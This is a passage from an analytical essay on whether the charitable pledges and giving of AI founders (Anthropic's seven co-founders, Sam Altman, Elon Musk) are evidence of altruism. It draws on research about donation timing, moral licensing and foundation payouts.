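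In an extreme case, when the share price is badly inflated, even a donor who cares only about money may gain by giving. In July 2020, news of a possible government contract briefly sent Kodak's shares from about $2 to as much as $60. George Karfunkel, a director, gave 3 million shares, nominally worth $112 million, to a religious charity he had started. Within days the price fell to $6, making the shares worth $18 million. At the 45% tax rate that Avci and colleagues assume, the deduction alone could have saved him about $50 million, more than the shares were soon worth, if he had enough income to use it. They don't settle whether he did anything wrong, and he later took back a third of the shares.

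This evidence shows that a large gift doesn't guarantee that the donor is scrupulous. It doesn't show that donors are less honest than other executives, because people who give no shares have no gifts to time. The evidence also suggests that rules made a difference. Yermack cites a study in which share prices fell by about 1% in the week after gifts to family foundations, but by only about 0.2% in the week after sales by chief executives, which the law restricts.

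### Company gifts and political influence

Companies also use charity to gain influence. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied grants by the foundations of large US corporations. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. Charities with a member of Congress on their board were also four times more likely than similar charities to receive a grant.

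The timing makes this persuasive. A factory in the district could explain why a company gives there, but not why its grants rise when the local representative changes committee. Other events could still coincide with the new committee seat, so the researchers checked the pattern in three ways. They estimated that 6.3% of corporate giving may be politically motivated, a sum equal to about 35% of what companies spend on federal lobbying.

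By the same estimate, politics doesn't explain the great majority of corporate giving. The study also covers gifts of company money, which cost an executive much less than personal gifts. It is a reason for outsiders to check who benefits from a gift. For example, a grant from an AI company to a charity close to a politician who regulates AI is weaker evidence of goodwill than an equal grant to a charity with no such ties.

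### Moral licensing

Giving could make executives' conduct worse. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for people's tendency to feel entitled to behave badly after doing something good. A founder who has pledged billions might feel that the pledge excuses some carelessness at work.

The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni looked for this effect among workers in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. They hired more than 1,500 people and introduced a social responsibility programme for some of them. The programme increased the number of workers who shirked their main duties by 24%, for example from 25 in 100 to about 31.

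The experiment provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect of any study here, because the researchers controlled which workers encountered the programme. It is also the furthest from a founder's situation, because the workers treated their employer's good deed, rather than one of their own, as licence to behave worse, and people hired for an experiment have little stake in the employer's success.

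Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found conflicting evidence. Full-time US workers said they would be less likely to lie to an employer that did good works, apparently because they would feel worse about doing so. This is weaker evidence than List and Momeni's, because it rests on what workers said they would do rather than what they did. Still, the conflict makes it hard to predict how an AI company's charitable programmes would affect its staff.

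Feng and colleagues found that chief executives involved with charities kept better accounts than others, the opposite of what we would expect if licensing were strong. Some may still use their good works as an excuse, but on average this effect must be weaker than whatever makes prosocial chief executives more honest.

### Decisions about dangerous technology

Disclosing bad news is the decision in this research that most resembles a safety decision. In an accounting study, Feng and colleagues found that prosocial chief executives were less likely to withhold bad news from shareholders. The link between charity work and honest accounts was also stronger at companies in financial distress, where the temptation to manipulate the figures is greater. This is mildly encouraging, because people worry most about what AI founders will do under pressure.

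Suppose charity work reduced the risk that an AI founder would hide a serious safety problem by the same proportion as it reduces accounting irregularities. An observer who put that risk at 20% for a founder with no charity involvement would then put it at about 17% for a founder who did charity work. Few regulators or employees would act differently because of a difference of three percentage points.

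There is also direct evidence that the link doesn't extend to every kind of decision. The published version of Feng and colleagues' first paper reports no significant difference between prosocial and other chief executives in research spending, capital investment or acquisitions, which determine what a company builds and how fast it grows. The paper did find that prosocial chief executives' companies carried less financial risk for themselves and their investors, but such a company could still sell a product that endangers other people.

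None of these studies tests technology founders separately. Their most persuasive method compares a company before and after a new chief executive arrives. It can't be used on a company that its founder still runs, because there is no period before the founder to compare.

Accounting also has fairly clear rules, and auditors check whether companies follow them, whereas decisions about AI often depend on disputed forecasts. An altruistic founder who thinks rivals would be more reckless might release a dangerous system sooner to stay ahead of them. Concern for others can therefore push a founder towards either caution or speed, depending on the founder's beliefs, and a donation is very little evidence of what those are.

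## The Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away shares worth about $112 billion at the November 2026 offer price, but they have given very little of that so far. The largest known gift is from Dario Amodei, who put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his holding, into donor-advised funds before the listing. The founders have had few chances to give, so this record counts only slightly against them. The promise is also weak evidence in their favour, because they can withdraw or delay it, and can fulfil it without losing control of the company.

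### The essay and the filing

The founders seem to have made the pledge well before they publicized it. They mentioned it in passing in a published conversation among themselves, and effective altruists were discussing it online by 2025. It became widely known in January 2026, when Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI, that "all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". He also complained that many rich people in technology had come to see philanthropy as "inevitably fraudulent or useless".

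In October 2026 Anthropic repeated the promise in its S-1 filing, but in narrower words, which Sataua quotes as "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes". Nearly all the founders' wealth is probably Anthropic stock, so the two versions come to about the same amount today, but they could diverge. Suppose a founder with 240 million shares sells half over ten years, keeps the cash, and then gives away 80% of the remaining shares. The gift would be 96 million shares, or 40% of the original stake. This would break the promise in the essay, but the founder could claim to have kept the one in the filing, because it sets no date for measuring the equity.

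The pledge covers seven people. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since the start and often appears in lists of its founders, but the filing's references to "co-founders" exclude him (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*).

The seven founders together held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing, roughly 10% of the company. The table shows the value of those shares at four prices from 2026.

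| Price of one share | All seven stakes | 80% of them | Average left to each founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (private funding round, May and June) | $99 billion | $79 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83.00 (offer price, November 18) | $140 billion | $112 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $111.50 (first public trade, November 19) | $188 billion | $150 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $87.64 (close on November 23) | $148 billion | $118 billion | $4.2 billion |

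The value of the pledge nearly doubled between the summer and the first trade, then fell by a fifth in three trading days. Estimates of the founders' wealth go out of date just as fast. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, put Clark's fortune at $23.3 billion on November 24, but at the previous day's closing price his remaining shares were worth about $21 billion.

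In the filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes adds that they aren't legally binding and that the timing, amounts and recipients remain undecided. This wording is weak evidence that the founders plan to back out. A company that describes a non-binding promise to investors has to make clear that it is non-binding, and a careful lawyer would insist on the same words however sincere the founders were. The founders' decision to leave the promise non-binding is more informative than the wording.

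"Philanthropic causes" is also a broad term. According to Sataua, the founders could keep the promise by giving to charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. A founder could therefore move $17 billion into a foundation, chair it, and pay out the legal minimum of about $850 million a year. That would keep the promise in full, although working charities might wait decades for most of the money.

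### What the founders would keep

The founders would keep almost all of their power after giving away 80% of their shares. The Founder LLC, a company the seven own together, holds a special share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A founder remains a member of the LLC, and helps decide how to vote that share, as long as he or she keeps at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares he or she held at the listing. That minimum is nearly 5 million shares, worth about $400 million. A founder who gave exactly the promised 80% would still have ten times as many.

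The founders have accepted one real limit on their power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created to protect its public mission, elects a majority of the company's board. The board can dismiss the chief executive, so in theory people outside the founders' group could remove Dario Amodei. Accepting this limit comes much closer than the pledge to distinguishing an altruist from someone who wants power.

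The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, doubts that the trust limits the founders much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust would take over only once enough founders had left, and even then he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trust could stop the founders if their staff had turned against them, but probably not if the staff agreed with them.

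In his essay, Amodei asked the leaders of the AI boom to give away their power as well as their wealth. The founders' pledge covers only wealth, so even fulfilling it completely would reveal almost nothing about how much they want power.

### Chances to give before and after the listing

Amodei's donor-advised funds show that a founder could give shares away while Anthropic was still private. Lichtenberg found the funds in the filing's table of shareholders as of September 30, 2026. Amodei no longer owns the 4.6 million shares they hold, though he still votes them under proxy agreements. The shares were worth about $270 million at the price of the last private round and about $400 million on November 23. He can't take them back, but it is unknown how much has gone on to working charities.

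The board had to approve any transfer of Anthropic stock, but it seems to have been willing to approve transfers to charity. Employees gave shares through donor-advised funds, and the early investors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Selling shares was probably harder than giving them away, since a sale needed a buyer as well as the board's approval. The founders could have given away far more than 2% before the listing if the board had agreed.

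The other six founders may also have donated shares without the filing showing it. Amodei's donated shares appear there only because he kept the voting rights, so a founder who gave shares outright would be listed as owning fewer. The founders' holdings range from 232 million shares, held by Sam McCandlish, to 244 million, a difference of about 5%. If all seven began with equal stakes, none of them can have given away or sold much more than the others.

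The seven founders also received nearly $2 billion in cash from the listing. After federal and state tax, each probably has more than $150 million, and no lockup applies to cash. Before the listing, one sceptic in an online discussion among effective altruists had said they would change their mind if the founders announced that they would sell a combined $1 billion of stock, keep none of the money, and name the organisations that would receive it. The founders have since sold almost twice that much, but days later Canelakes reported that they had still not decided who would receive their giving.

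On November 20 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that one of the founders would soon make a large donation to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. He did not name the founder or give an amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). The donation would help children, but it would also please an administration that has power over Anthropic and has attacked effective altruism. It would therefore be weaker evidence of altruism than an equal gift to a charity with no link to the government.

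Most of the founders' shares are under a lockup that could last until November 18, 2027, or end sooner, after the company reports its third-quarter results that year. Some of their shares become eligible for release in mid-May 2027. Until then, a founder who gives little beyond the cash from the listing has a good excuse.

### The employees' scheme

About half of Anthropic's employees have made a firmer commitment than its founders, through a programme in which they give shares to charity and the company adds more. Canelakes reports that Anthropic matches the shares of longer-serving staff three to one and those of newer staff one to one. According to one online account, for most of the company's history employees could pledge up to half of their equity on these terms when they joined.

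The news site TechCrunch, whose figures Canelakes cites, estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. If half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees made these pledges, the average is close to $9 million each, though the earliest staff probably account for most of the total.

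How binding these pledges are depends on whether the shares have reached a donor-advised fund. Several participants in the online discussions believed that the employees' promises were legally binding because the shares had already gone into such funds, though one of them wanted confirmation. They are right about any share that has been transferred, because the charity that runs the fund then owns it, although that share may not have helped anyone yet. A share that an employee has promised but not yet transferred is less secure, and TechCrunch's figure for pledged stock may include both kinds. The Associated Press reported that many employees can't sell or give the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027.

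Because of the match, an employee could give without being very altruistic. Suppose an employee values a dollar received by a charity as much as v dollars of their own. Ignoring tax, they will give without a match only if v is greater than 1. With a three-to-one match, the charity receives four dollars for each dollar they give, so they will give if 4v is greater than 1, or v is greater than 0.25. Someone who doesn't care about charity at all, with v at zero, still loses a dollar for every dollar given, so they will give nothing. A matched gift is therefore evidence of some concern for others, but it doesn't identify the most generous employees.

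A binding promise was practical at Anthropic. The company had a procedure for moving private shares irrevocably into charitable funds. Hundreds or thousands of ordinary staff used it, and Amodei's 4.6 million shares may have gone through it as well. The founders still chose a revocable promise for the other 78% of their shares.

There are two reasons for that choice besides reluctance, but neither seems strong enough to explain why so little went in. Unlike an employee giving away half of a few million dollars, a founder has to decide how to spend $17 billion and worry about who will vote the shares. But a donor-advised fund leaves the choice of charities until later, and proxy agreements like Amodei's deal with the votes.

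### The company's own fund

News reports often combine the founders' pledge with a separate gift by the company. In October 2026, about a month before the listing, Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $74 billion on November 23. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, which would make the next addition possible at about $124.50 a share.

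The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). It has no timetable. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it will govern the fund.

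All the shareholders pay for the fund, because issuing new shares makes each existing share worth a little less. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so about nine tenths of the cost falls on other people, but the fund still leaves each founder roughly $1 billion poorer on paper. A founder who cared only about money would have approved it only if the goodwill was worth that much. It might have been, since the company was preparing for its listing while the public was turning against AI, as Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*. An outsider can't give the founders credit for the fund's whole $74 billion, or even be sure that they deserve credit for their own share of it.

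Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". That figure seems to combine the fund with the promises of staff and founders. By the estimates above, the fund is 5% of the company, the employees' stock and the match are a little under 5%, and 80% of the founders' stakes is 8%. The founders' promise, which they can withdraw, is therefore the largest part of the total.

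In July 2026 Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns for AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. This was political spending, not charity, but it may be more relevant to safety than a charitable gift, because the rules the group wants would bind Amodei's own company. However, large AI companies can benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals more. The donation was about one fourteen-thousandth of his stake at that summer's price, equivalent to $14 for a household with $200,000.

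### Evidence for and against sincerity

Dario Amodei was giving to charity long before he was rich. He was the 43rd person to sign the 10% Pledge. In June 2010, he wrote a guest post about his previous year's donations for the blog of GiveWell, a research group that recommends highly effective charities. He was still a doctoral student or had just finished his doctorate. He had given $10,000 to GiveWell alone, which would be a third of a typical doctoral student's income of $30,000.

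These early gifts are the best evidence of sincerity from any of the founders. Amodei had no company to promote, the sacrifice was large, and only a few charity-evaluation enthusiasts were likely to notice. The gifts show that he cared about helping strangers when he had almost nothing, which makes it more likely that he still does, but that was sixteen years ago and his values may have changed.

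Jared Kaplan, another founder, says that in the same period he and Amodei shared a car to an event for holders of an academic fellowship and spent the journey discussing how to find the charities that do the most good. "We had so much largesse to, sort of, disperse," he joked in a 2025 talk that the Associated Press reported. Kaplan was already a billionaire when he told the story and had an interest in how it sounded, so it adds only a little to what the blog post shows.

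Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the board of GiveWell. GiveWell's published records show that she is the board member who evaluates its chief executive, which takes real work. She is also married to Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder who joined Anthropic in 2025, so family ties may partly explain her seat. As with the chief executives on charity boards, the seat doesn't show how much she gives. There is much less evidence about the other four founders.

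Sceptics point to the founders' growing distance from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and said she thought the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee and the philosopher who has written on signalling, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Many effective altruists found this hard to believe. At the time, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and several of Anthropic's first investors came from the movement.

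An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that the quotes were misleading, but that journalists look for a person's most damaging remarks and few people look good under that treatment. The employee still wished the company were less evasive. The critics' better argument was about honesty. One wrote that they now trusted the founders less to tell the truth when the stakes were higher.

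The founders' distance from effective altruism matters less to the question of whether they will give. A person can drop an unpopular label and keep the values, and the movement's reputation was poor after Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. The distance could still matter indirectly, because someone who leaves a community where donating is the norm has fewer friends who will ask, five years later, what they did with the money.

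Sceptics also cite the Giving Pledge, since fewer than half of the signers who have died seem to have given what they promised. That record is a poor guide to what much younger donors will do, but it should still lower confidence in the founders' pledge, because nearly all of those signers presumably meant to keep their promise when they signed.

A promise without named recipients may also give the founders influence before they pay anything. Charities are already preparing for donations. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply many more mobile phones to people who need one to receive the money. Groups that study AI safety, and might otherwise criticise Anthropic, also hope for grants. One participant in the online debate argued that people may soften their criticism because their funders hold Anthropic stock or might one day, whether or not any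 founder wants them to. The founders could reduce this effect by naming recipients early or letting someone else choose them.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of the giving differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in philanthropy, a figure that counts intended giving and includes companies other than Anthropic. Another forecaster guessed that Anthropic's staff would give only $250 million to $1 billion in total, mostly in the first few years. The forecaster reasoned that even people who choose a career in order to donate typically give about 5% of their income.

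The low guess now looks far too low. Someone pointed out in a reply that it left out the company's match and the shares that employees had already set aside. Amodei's donor-advised funds alone now hold $400 million of stock. The same person worried that Anthropic's staff would be so busy that they would put off decisions about giving until AI had already transformed the world. Others expected people who think AI will soon change everything to hurry to give. Both reactions seem plausible among Anthropic's staff.

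There are fewer forecasts for the founders. One effective altruist guessed that those with ties to the movement would give about 30% of what they had promised and that the others would give a low percentage. At the November 23 price, 30% of an average founder's promise is about $5 billion. A founder who gave that much would fall far short of the pledge but would still be one of the largest donors in the world.

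The sceptic who wanted to see $1 billion of stock sold for charity also offered to bet, at even odds, that Dario Amodei would give less than $1 billion before June 2027. The offer implies that the sceptic thought this at least slightly more likely than not. The sceptic would accept Amodei's own figures and count gifts to any registered US charity, provided the money had actually been transferred. Nobody in the discussion seems to have taken the bet. One person who expected the founders to give much more pointed out that there are seven of them, so others may give a lot even if Amodei doesn't.

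The bet is a poor test because of the lockup, whose terms became public later. At $87.64 a share, $1 billion is about 11 million shares, less than 5% of his stake, but the first of his shares are unlikely to become available until about two weeks before the deadline. The bet's terms also leave it unclear whether the 4.6 million shares he has already transferred to a donor-advised fund count. They might, since a registered charity runs the fund, but the sceptic presumably wanted the money to reach someone who would use it.

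Amodei giving $1 billion by the deadline would be stronger evidence that he will keep the pledge than not giving it would be that he won't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance he will keep it, and that a founder who will keep it has a 30% chance of giving the money by the deadline, compared with 2% for one who won't. The observer's estimate would rise to 94% if Amodei gave the money, but fall only to 42% if he didn't. The same bet with a deadline at the end of 2028 would be a much fairer test, since a sincere founder would have had a year without any lockup by then.

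### Making the promise binding

Another effective altruist proposed asking or pressing the founders to make their pledges legally binding, based on the record of the Giving Pledge, where good intentions often seem to have faded. Critics replied that some donors' finances and plans are too complicated to write into a contract, and that even a contract might be reversible in practice. A will is simpler, but the donor can rewrite it.

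The easiest method for Anthropic's founders is the one Amodei has already used, a donor-advised fund. Once the lockup ends, a founder could move 80% of his or her shares into the fund in a single transfer, choose the charities later, and perhaps arrange to keep voting the shares. The founder would also remain in the Founder LLC. He or she would lose only the freedom to keep the money or spend it on something other than charity.

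The freedom to spend the money on anything could matter to an altruist. A donor-advised fund can't pay for election campaigns and isn't well suited to starting a company. A founder who expects AI to cause a crisis within a few years may want to hold money that can be spent on anything at short notice, including on Anthropic itself if it runs short in a race with less careful rivals. One participant in the online debate expected the founders to put most of their capital into the race until the crisis and to make their gifts around the time it came. A selfish founder could give the same explanation for keeping the money.

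This is a much weaker reason against binding part of the stake than against binding all of it. A founder who made half of the pledge binding, about $8 billion at November's price, would still have $13 billion free for emergencies. Any lockup that prevents founders from transferring the shares will have ended by November 2027.

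## Sam Altman and Elon Musk: two signers of the Giving Pledge

Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both signed the Giving Pledge, but their other choices are better evidence of their motives. Altman runs OpenAI without directly owning any shares in it, which is good evidence that he doesn't do the job for money but does little to show that he is an altruist. Musk has put about $8 billion of Tesla shares into his own foundation, which sends most of its grants to another nonprofit he founded. Since 2020, the foundation's grants to organisations he doesn't control have amounted to only about 0.05% of his current fortune.

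### Altman's pledge

Altman signed the pledge in May 2024 with his husband, the technology investor Oliver Mulherin. Forbes estimated Altman's fortune at about $1 billion at the time, most of it from investments (Pollard, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins the ranks of Warren Buffett*). In their letter, the couple credited their success to the people who built "the scaffolding of society" and promised to "pay it forward". Altman said he wanted to give to "technology that helps create abundance for people", but technology investors already fund similar work in the hope of making a profit.

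Altman's signing of the Giving Pledge is weak evidence of altruism for the reasons that apply to any signer, and its timing makes it weaker. He signed six months after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and then reinstated him, when he still had an unusual need for good publicity. There is also little other evidence of his giving, since the Institute for Policy Studies gave no estimate of it.

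### Going without shares

Altman's lack of equity is more informative. In a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI, through an old investment by the start-up funder Y Combinator. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that he also called going without shares a mistake.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held equity worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The forum post *$1 billion is not enough* puts the foundation's stake at 27%. These figures imply that OpenAI was worth about $520 billion. Each 1% that Altman might have owned would therefore have been worth about $5 billion, five times his whole fortune in 2024.

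Suppose a founder could take shares worth $5 billion, and either refuses them or gives them all to charity. Neither choice makes the founder richer. Refusing is stronger evidence against greed, because the founder can't later decide to keep the money, gets no tax deduction and has no grants to hand out. A pledge to give the shares away some day is much weaker evidence than either.

But refusing shares is an odd choice for an altruist. If a founder refuses $5 billion in shares, that value goes to the other shareholders. A nonprofit that owns 27% of the company gains about $1.35 billion, and the other investors gain the remaining $3.65 billion. An altruist who took the shares and donated them could send the full $5 billion to charity. As with matched gifts earlier, let v be how much the founder values a dollar received by charity compared with a dollar of their own. Donating the shares is worthwhile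 if v is greater than 1. Refusing them for the nonprofit's sake is worthwhile only if v is greater than 1/0.27, or about 3.7, and even then donating them would be better.

An altruist might still refuse shares to avoid a conflict of interest. A chief executive who owns 3% of an AI company may lose billions by delaying a dangerous product, much more than one who owns no shares. Giving the shares to charity later doesn't remove this conflict, because a sincere donor who plans to spend $10 billion of stock on fighting malaria still has a strong reason to want the share price to rise. That donor might take the same risks for the charities that a selfish owner would take for personal gain.

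Altman has gone without shares in OpenAI, so he would lose almost nothing if the company went public and its share price fell. This is the best case for treating his choice as a sign of commitment to OpenAI's mission. Mark Guiducci of Vanity Fair asked him what would happen if the price dropped because OpenAI missed its profit targets. "Then it falls," Altman said. "Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." His answer is easier to believe because he has so little to lose. However, a chief executive can also want a high share price because it pays for computing power and keeps the company ahead of its rivals, and going without shares doesn't weaken that motive.

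### Why it cost him trust

Altman told Guiducci that having no equity had become "this big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about the world that way. Distrust is reasonable for an observer who fears ambition more than greed. In the earlier example, 30% of founders are altruists, 40% mainly want money and 30% mainly want power. Suppose that 20% of the altruists, 1% of those who want money and 40% of those who want power would go without shares. The figure for altruists is low because many would rather take the shares and donate them.

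| Main motive | Before the founder goes without shares | After |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 30% | 33% |
| Money | 40% | 2% |
| Power | 30% | 65% |

With these invented numbers, the founder's choice makes greed very unlikely, barely changes the chance of altruism and more than doubles the chance that the founder mainly wants power. This result depends on the assumption that power-seekers are more willing than altruists to go without shares. If the two groups were equally willing, the chances of altruism and power-seeking would each rise to about 49%.

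People can also predict what an owner wants. Employees and investors who hold shares know that a chief executive with a large stake gains and loses along with them. When the chief executive has no stake, they have to guess what motivates that person, and some will suspect a hidden reward.

Guiducci asked Altman whether he did the job for power. Altman answered that this "would be closer to true", then said that no other job was as interesting or had as much impact, and that he hoped to leave a mark. Someone who wanted to hide a love of power would probably have denied it, so the answer is slight evidence that he is honest. It also supports the suspicion that he wants power, which makes people trust him less. He said he used to be very motivated by money but that there is no more "stuff" he wants, which is why he wishes he had taken the stock.

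Altman seems to have lost little influence by not owning shares in OpenAI. He got his job back in 2023 without a direct stake, so his influence over the company must have come from something other than ownership. His case resembles the Anthropic founders' pledge, which also involves giving up wealth while keeping one's position.

If Altman received shares now, he could put them directly into a donor-advised fund. He would be no richer, and charities would get money that now belongs to other investors. This would not show whether he wants power, but it would be better evidence of altruism than owning no shares.

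### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth isn't evidence of Altman's generosity, because he never owned it. The nonprofit took its present name in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its operating business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, for a total of $167 billion. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that this makes it one of the richest charities in the United States, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

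In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.025% of its year-end holdings. A 5% payout, the minimum for private foundations, would have been more than $8 billion. The comparison is harsh because the restructuring happened only in October and the holdings are shares in a private company.

Giving has sped up since then. TMTPost reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it. Its science grants include more than $125 million for public research data. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced this funding in *Public Data for Health*, where they argue that some valuable datasets will never exist without such funding because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them.

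Another $50 million is going to 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The money is unrestricted, and the groups can use any company's AI tools or none. But the fund encourages them to explore AI, so it might still enlarge the market for OpenAI's products. That makes it weaker evidence of goodwill than the research grants.

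Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of $167 billion, the same share of their wealth that the richest American households give in a year. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that the foundation should be spending tens of billions a year, because OpenAI's leaders expect AI to transform the world soon. If they are right, money that arrives in 2035 may come too late. The post suggests several places that could take billions now, including GiveWell and GiveDirectly.

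A sceptic in the discussion replied that giving away even $10 billion productively is nearly impossible. Evidence about which charities work is sparse and hard to interpret, and a funder without expertise can't easily tell which experts to hire. Huge grants also attract fraud and mediocre projects. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that grew out of effective altruism, needed years of trial and error before it could give away $1 billion in a year.

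The author answered that the foundation can hire experienced people, and noted that it had already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving. Global health already has people who know how to evaluate programmes. Keeping waste below 10% is also far easier than keeping it below 0.1%, and the extra waste is probably worth accepting if people die because of delay.

The sceptic has the better case against spending tens of billions in the first year, but the author is more convincing about a smaller sum. The author estimates that filling the existing funding gaps at GiveWell and GiveDirectly would take $2 billion to $3 billion, and the sceptic never showed why spending that much would go badly. A foundation with $167 billion could do it for less than 2% of its holdings, though it would need to sell some shares or borrow against them.

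Altman says a nonprofit will still govern OpenAI after it goes public and that the mission will come first when it conflicts with profit. A better test of that promise than faster grants would be whether the foundation overrules the company when doing so lowers the value of its own $167 billion in holdings.

### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Musk helped fund OpenAI when it was purely a nonprofit. According to the encyclopedia article *Musk Foundation*, his foundation gave $25 million directly to nonprofits from 2002 to 2018, and nearly half of it went to OpenAI. Giving to a nonprofit bought no shares, so greed is a poor explanation for it.

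The gift was small for him, however. The Giving Pledge is for people with at least a billion dollars, and $12 million is 1.2% of that. The gift also supported a technology whose development Musk wanted to influence. He has since founded a rival, xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, and he and OpenAI faced each other at trial that year. Fear that others would build AI carelessly could explain both the early gifts and the rival company, but so could a wish to control the technology himself.

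Altman gave OpenAI his work and Musk gave it money, and neither got direct ownership in return. This is better evidence against greed than their signing the Giving Pledge, but it doesn't show whether either man was seeking power.

### The Musk Foundation's late payments

Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012 and has not taken Peter Thiel's advice to leave it. His main charitable vehicle is the Musk Foundation, which he and his brother Kimbal started in 2001. Tronco (2026) reported in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* that the foundation held about $16 billion at the end of 2025. Most of its assets are Tesla shares.

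Nearly all of Musk's giving came in 2021 and 2022. In 2021 he gave away $5.7 billion of Tesla shares without naming the recipient. A tax filing a year later showed that the shares had gone to his own foundation (Alexander, 2022, *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*). He gave roughly $2 billion more in 2022. If gifts count when they enter a foundation, his giving equals about 1% of a fortune that Forbes put at $812 billion in November 2026.

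Tax savings offset part of Musk's 2021 gift. He sold $16 billion of Tesla shares that year and faced a large tax bill. Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026) cites two estimates of what the gift saved him. The New York Times estimated that he avoided up to $2 billion in capital gains tax. Steve Latham, who founded a company that handles gifts of shares, estimated a total saving of up to $4.58 billion, assuming that Musk paid California's top tax rate. By Latham's estimate, giving the shares away left Musk only about $1.1 billion worse off than selling them would have.

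Latham also calculated that the gift equalled exactly 30% of Musk's income. This is weak evidence that he chose the amount for tax reasons, though the timing of the gift clearly suited him. Novaknown concludes that he chose it to get the largest possible deduction, but 30% is the limit for gifts to public charities. The limit for private foundations is 20%, which would have let him deduct only about two thirds of the gift that year.

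The foundation has been slow to pass the money on. In 2022 it paid out $160 million, $234 million below that year's 5% minimum, according to Gizmodo (2024). It has until the end of the following year to make up any shortfall before a 30% penalty tax applies.

The Musk Foundation's 2024 *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* reports that it distributed $474.4 million that year, including a few small expenses. Of this, $421.8 million covered what it still owed for 2023. Only $52.6 million counted towards the $446.2 million minimum for 2024, so the foundation had to distribute the other $393.6 million in 2025. It gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, which was enough to cover that shortfall but left almost nothing to count towards the 2025 minimum.

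Using the extra year to pay is legal, and many foundations occasionally do so. *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), Internazionale's Italian version of an investigation by The Economist, found that the Musk Foundation had used it for all four years on record. Waiting also shrank the debt relative to the foundation's assets. The $393.6 million it owed was 4.4% of its average assets in 2024, but only 2.7% of what it held by December because Tesla's share price had risen so much.

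A steady delay of one year does charities limited harm. The destination of the payments matters more for judging Musk's commitment.

### A second nonprofit

Most of the money goes to a nonprofit called The Foundation, which Musk set up to run a science-focused school in Texas and eventually a university. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's personal fortune, leads The Foundation, which has the same address as the Musk Foundation. The table's 2023 figures come from Bloomberg Tax's *Musk’s Foundation Sent Most of Its Millions to His Entities* (2024), the 2024 figures from the tax return, and the 2025 figures from Tronco.

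| Year | Total given | Given to The Foundation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $237 million | $137 million | 58% |
| 2024 | $474 million | $370 million | 78% |
| 2025 | nearly $400 million | over $310 million | over 75% |

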